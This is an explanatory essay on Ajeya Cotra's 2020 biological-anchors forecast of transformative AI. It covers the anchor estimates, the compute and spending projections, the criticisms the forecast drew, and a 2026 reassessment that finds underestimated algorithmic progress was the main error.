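Some other early forecasts look better so far. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted around 2000 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, would arrive in the late 2020s.

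### From a brain to a date

Cotra wrote her report in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how soon advanced AI might come. She tried to date transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and she assumed that a developer would get there by training one very large model. Her procedure had five steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs.
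2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra made six estimates, each "anchored" to a different fact about biology.
3. Give each anchor a weight for how plausible it seems, and combine them.
4. Project how fast better algorithms will shrink the requirement, and how fast the amount of computation that developers can afford will grow.
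5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

For the first step, Cotra used a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computation at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A simple count gives about 10¹⁵, the middle of that range, since the brain has up to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on roughly one signal a second, and a signal may correspond to about one operation. Cotra then assumed that an AI would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's. If the AI resembled the networks of 2020, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, roughly a hundred times as many as Kimi K3.

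| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes some multiple of the computation a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tries lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tries lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
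| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tries lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes even more than the evolution anchor suggests | – | 10% |

Each median is the middle of a distribution that spans many orders of magnitude. The running total of the weights, counted from the top row, passes 50% in the medium-horizon row, which Cotra considered the most likely.

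### Thirty-two years of thinking

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into a worker at the height of their powers, so the computation involved is

$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP per second} \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The Allen Institute used about this much for the main pretraining run of Olmo 3, which is useful but nowhere near transformative.

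Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ to be enough either. She raised the figure about a thousandfold, mainly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also have an inherited head start, as Amodei argues.

AlphaStar used about 10²³ FLOP in 2019 and cost around a million dollars. She argued that if a few hundred times as much computation would produce an AI worth trillions of dollars, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, and it was one reason she gave the anchor so little weight.

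### How long is one try?

Three of the anchors differ only in what Cotra called the effective horizon length. This is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse at its task. For predicting the next word, the horizon is about a second. For running a company, it could be years. Cotra's formula for the training computation is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times 1700\,P^{0.8}$$

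where *F* is the model's FLOP per second, *H* is the horizon in seconds, and the last part is the number of tries needed to train *P* weights, which she took from experience with existing networks.

For example, she estimated the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed 3 billion weights, 10¹¹ FLOP per second and a horizon of one hour. Training would take about 65 billion tries and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. She thought the cost explained why nobody had built one.

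Cotra's short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, her medium ones from there to about 12 days, and her long ones from there to 32 years, with a median of a year. Moving up a category multiplies the training compute by about a thousand or more, and she called the choice of horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for long horizons is an analogy with evolution. People can learn new skills quickly, and natural selection probably produced that ability by testing brains over whole lifetimes. A developer who had to train that ability from scratch might need trials of a similar length.

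The case for short horizons is that long tasks often break down into short ones. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of an essay. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay one sentence at a time, without being trained on a million complete essays. Some researchers also told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training.

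The genome anchor combines a long horizon with far fewer weights. Natural selection searched through genomes of about 750 million bytes instead of whole brains, and perhaps AI researchers could find something as compact. A model with 400,000 times fewer weights than a brain-sized network would need about 30,000 times fewer tries, which is roughly the difference between the long-horizon and genome estimates.

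Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model soon, since each weight would have to be used in millions of operations per second. She also noted that mice have about as much DNA as people. If genome size determined the cost of training, a mouse-sized model that learned video games quickly would have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020, and nobody had managed it. Alexander added that a Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours. Cotra kept the genome anchor at 10%, mainly as a guess about how much of a model's training would need long attempts at a task.

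### When would anyone be able to pay?

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

The table shows a simplified version for the medium-horizon anchor, in which the requirement halves every 2.5 years and the economy starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

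| | 2025 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $32 billion | $440 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| Affordable FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 4.5 × 10³¹ |
| Required FLOP | 7.5 × 10³³ | 5 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ |

The affordable amount of computation exceeds the required amount shortly before 2045. According to a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI, the model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 when it included all the anchors and their full distributions. Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

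Alexander found it a little suspicious that four of the six anchors gave dates within about twenty years of 2050, even though the raw figures behind them ranged from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹. Much of this clustering occurs because the gap in the table between the required and affordable amounts shrinks tenfold every two and a half years until spending reaches its limit. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in the requirement moves the date by less than eight years.

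### Twenty watts

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long criticism of the forecast, written as a dialogue. He noted that a human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people fail to notice only because they understand so little about how either turns computation into thought. In his view, the amount of computation in the brain therefore can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

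Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notes that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. Using a rough figure for the Moon's size and assuming that ships double in size every 18 years, the scientist predicts 2052. The scientist has extrapolated ship size because it is easy to extrapolate, but it is irrelevant to the problem.

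The objection is strong against anyone who says that AI will arrive when training runs reach a particular anchor. By Paul Bartha's standard for analogies, they would need a reason to think that computation and intelligence are connected in AI as they are in brains. The evidence for that in 2020 was only modest. Bigger networks did better, and Cotra thought the AI of the time was somewhere between a bee and a mouse in both size and ability.

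Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended a weaker use of the method, which is to set a rough latest date for AI. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, someone can do it once it is affordable, unless someone has already found a cheaper way. This argument assumes that a very wasteful method would succeed with enough computation, but not that AI uses computation as a brain does.

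This answers the point about watts, but it relies on the brute-force method working at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he suspected that a network of GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Nobody has run that exact experiment, but language models have improved far past that level, and pretraining is still the first stage of making them. Karnofsky's assumption has held up much better than Yudkowsky's doubt. A bound is less useful than a date, though, and most readers remembered 2050 as a date. Cotra had offered it as a median. She warned that the model probably gave too high a chance for the next few years, when other bottlenecks would matter, and too low a chance for the distant future, when people would have found other routes.

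Yudkowsky also objected to treating better algorithms as if they only reduced the amount of computing needed. If algorithms double in efficiency every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have matched the AI of 2021 when given about fifty times as much computing, but they plainly couldn't. In a reply that Alexander quotes, Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range in which more computing helps, and that newer algorithms help mainly by widening that range. Paul Christiano's figures for chess fit this. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, but no realistic amount of computing would let 1995 software play at the level of 2015.

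Forecasters combine the two kinds of progress into a single number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The chess example shows that this number is a reasonable measure over a few years but means less the further back one looks, and is a poor measure over twenty years.

Yudkowsky thought AI would come well before 2050 because researchers would find new methods that learn more like a child and less like evolution. He has been right about the direction so far. Alexander credits him for that but notes that the fast progress came mostly from the approach Yudkowsky expected to run out.

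### One number out of several

The most useful criticism turned out to be a different one, from the blogger Nostalgebraist. He thought that the report, for all its pages about brains and worms, depended on a simple assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If that continued for enough decades, one of the anchors was bound to become affordable. He added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image recognition, and that Cotra had said she had spent the least time on that part.

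In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten published Alexander's account of what had gone wrong. By then forecasters were mostly debating dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander relied on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra and a successor, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements. The figures are yearly multiples. The first figure for training compute does not come from Alexander but follows from the other two in its column.

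| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error comes from algorithms. Cotra had largely foreseen the enormous growth in spending on computing.

Alexander says that the forecast involved crossing twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the distance from GPT-3's training run to the medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, this takes

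$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g} \text{ years}$$

which is about 22 years when *g* is 3.6 and about 12 years when it is 10.7. Counting from 2020, the dates are 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected spending to slow down after 2025. In the simplified table above, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year at first, and at that rate the same distance takes 30 years. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, which also lets AI speed up AI research, it gave 2030.

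Cotra started from a finding by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She thought progress would be slower on a transformative task, because researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built yet, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. If she had kept the 16-month halving time, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, and the 22 years would have become 18. Most of the error was therefore already in Hernandez and Brown's figure. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

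Sensitivity tests should have exposed this, but they are easy to do badly. In 2022 Alexander changed the anchor weights, price trend, spending limit, economic growth and rate of algorithmic progress all at once. The median moved only from 2052 to 2065, because some changes made the forecast earlier and others made it later, so they partly cancelled out. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, had complained that the report used single values for its most important rates. If Cotra had used a range for each, as she did for the anchors, her forecast would have given more probability to early dates.

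### Did the method fail, or only an input?

Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that Alexander was too kind and that the method itself had failed. One compared it with physicists' rough estimates, in which multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives an answer within a factor of five of the truth. This works only when the guesser roughly understands each quantity, such as how often people buy cars, and nobody understood how much computation a mind requires. Averaging six guesses doesn't help if none of them is connected to the answer. The critic thought that including a guess based on the world's worms should have made readers suspicious of the other five.

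Alexander had written that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. This is true of the median, but it's a weak defence of the worm-based estimate, which adds nothing if it is harmless only because another estimate is equally far off in the opposite direction.

The critics were less convincing about the cause of the error. The same anchors gave 2030 once Crox corrected the growth rates, so the anchors didn't produce the late date. That doesn't show the anchors were right. The 2030 date agrees with what forecasters expected in early 2026, but it can't yet be checked against the actual arrival of transformative AI.

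They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's new methods had appeared. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that roughly coincides with the arrival of these reasoning models. The critics counted this as the kind of shift that forecasts from trend lines miss. Alexander considered it too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. Reasoning models still begin with pretraining, so they hardly replaced the old approach. But a lasting speedup of that size would shift any forecast based on the earlier trend by years.

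### The rate keeps moving

Even 10.7 may be too low. Tests of AI become useless for long-term comparisons within a few years, once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by using models scored on more than one test to place many tests and models on a single scale. The paper estimates that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year, twice the figure Alexander used. With training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year and cross twelve orders of magnitude in nine years.

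On this estimate, algorithms account for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, guesses that their share of overall progress is perhaps 60% or 80%.

Cotra now studies these trends at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

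This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss doesn't fall in proportion to effective compute, and OpenAI measured loss only on its own code. The jump may also come from a backlog of research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If the jump is mostly a backlog, the average over the whole period is a better guide, at about 0.047 a year, or twice the old rate. Either way, Cotra's 2020 model treated each rate as a smooth trend, and the real one has jumped at least once.

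In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He warned that loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He also wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI abilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable of their time. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays Anthropic's clarification that the compute figure includes post-training. A reader replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

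Cotra expected that a developer could afford 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a quarter of that, so they can't have got ahead of her forecast by using more computing than she expected.

### The anchors and the models of 2026

The anchors assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison with Kaplan's figure has to allow for six years of better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 matches a 2020 run of 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If they become six times as efficient each year, it matches a 2020 run of 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The table compares these figures with each anchor's median.

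| Anchor | Median, 2020 methods | If algorithms improved 3-fold a year | If algorithms improved 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 7 times over | 470 times over |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 140 times short | 2 times short |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 41,000 times short | 640 times short |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 410,000 times short | 6,400 times short |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 1.4 billion times short | 21 million times short |
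| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 1.4 trillion times short | 21 billion times short |

For models that used much less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the shortfalls are larger.

The computing used to train today's models has passed the median of the lifetime anchor, which Cotra considered the least likely of the six, and may be close to that of the short-horizon anchor. These models are not yet transformative, so the lifetime anchor looks somewhat too low, though much less absurd than it did in 2020. The long-horizon and evolution anchors look far too high, because models trained with a tiny fraction of those amounts already do much of what Cotra thought might require them.

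Alexander draws a different lesson about horizons. He argues that METR's finding that AI systems can complete tasks that take people hours rules out the short-horizon anchor, because models have moved past tasks that take seconds without becoming AGI. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for feedback in training. Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, where the wait is a single token, yet they can work for hours. This is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor, but it isn't decisive, because developers now also use reinforcement learning on much longer tasks, and nobody outside the companies knows how much that contributes to the models' abilities.

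### Biology or trend lines?

The forecast date depended mostly on the trend lines. Making an anchor ten times larger delays the forecast date by 1.8 years at the growth rate Alexander attributes to Cotra, and by one year at the rate Epoch AI measured. The entire range from the raw lifetime figure to the evolution anchor spans seventeen orders of magnitude, which amounts to 31 years at the first rate and 17 at the second. A seemingly modest change in the yearly rate therefore moved the forecast about as much as replacing the medium-horizon anchor with one a million times smaller would have.

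Uncertainty about the brain matters more than this suggests, because it enters the calculation twice. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the matching network needs ten times as much computation to run and has ten times as many weights to train, so training it takes nearly a hundred times as much computation. Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from a hundred times below its midpoint to a hundred times above, which amounts to six or seven years in each direction at the slower rate. That is substantial, but smaller than the uncertainty about algorithms.

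The biology did help with the vaguer question of whether human-level AI was worth taking seriously. In 2020 many people assumed that it was centuries away or not worth thinking about. The anchors gave a reason to think that enough computing power might be available this century, under almost any assumption about how AI would have to learn. A guess between 10²⁸ and 10³⁸ FLOP would have produced much the same dates, but it would have been hard to justify without the biology.

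Even after transformative AI arrives, it may remain unclear whether the anchors were any good. If a developer trained the first such model in 2030 with 10²⁷ FLOP, the compute needed to match it with 2020 methods would depend on how fast algorithms had improved. With threefold improvement a year since 2020, it would be about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and the short-horizon anchor would look nearly right. With sixfold improvement, it would be about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is close to the medium-horizon anchor that Cotra favoured.
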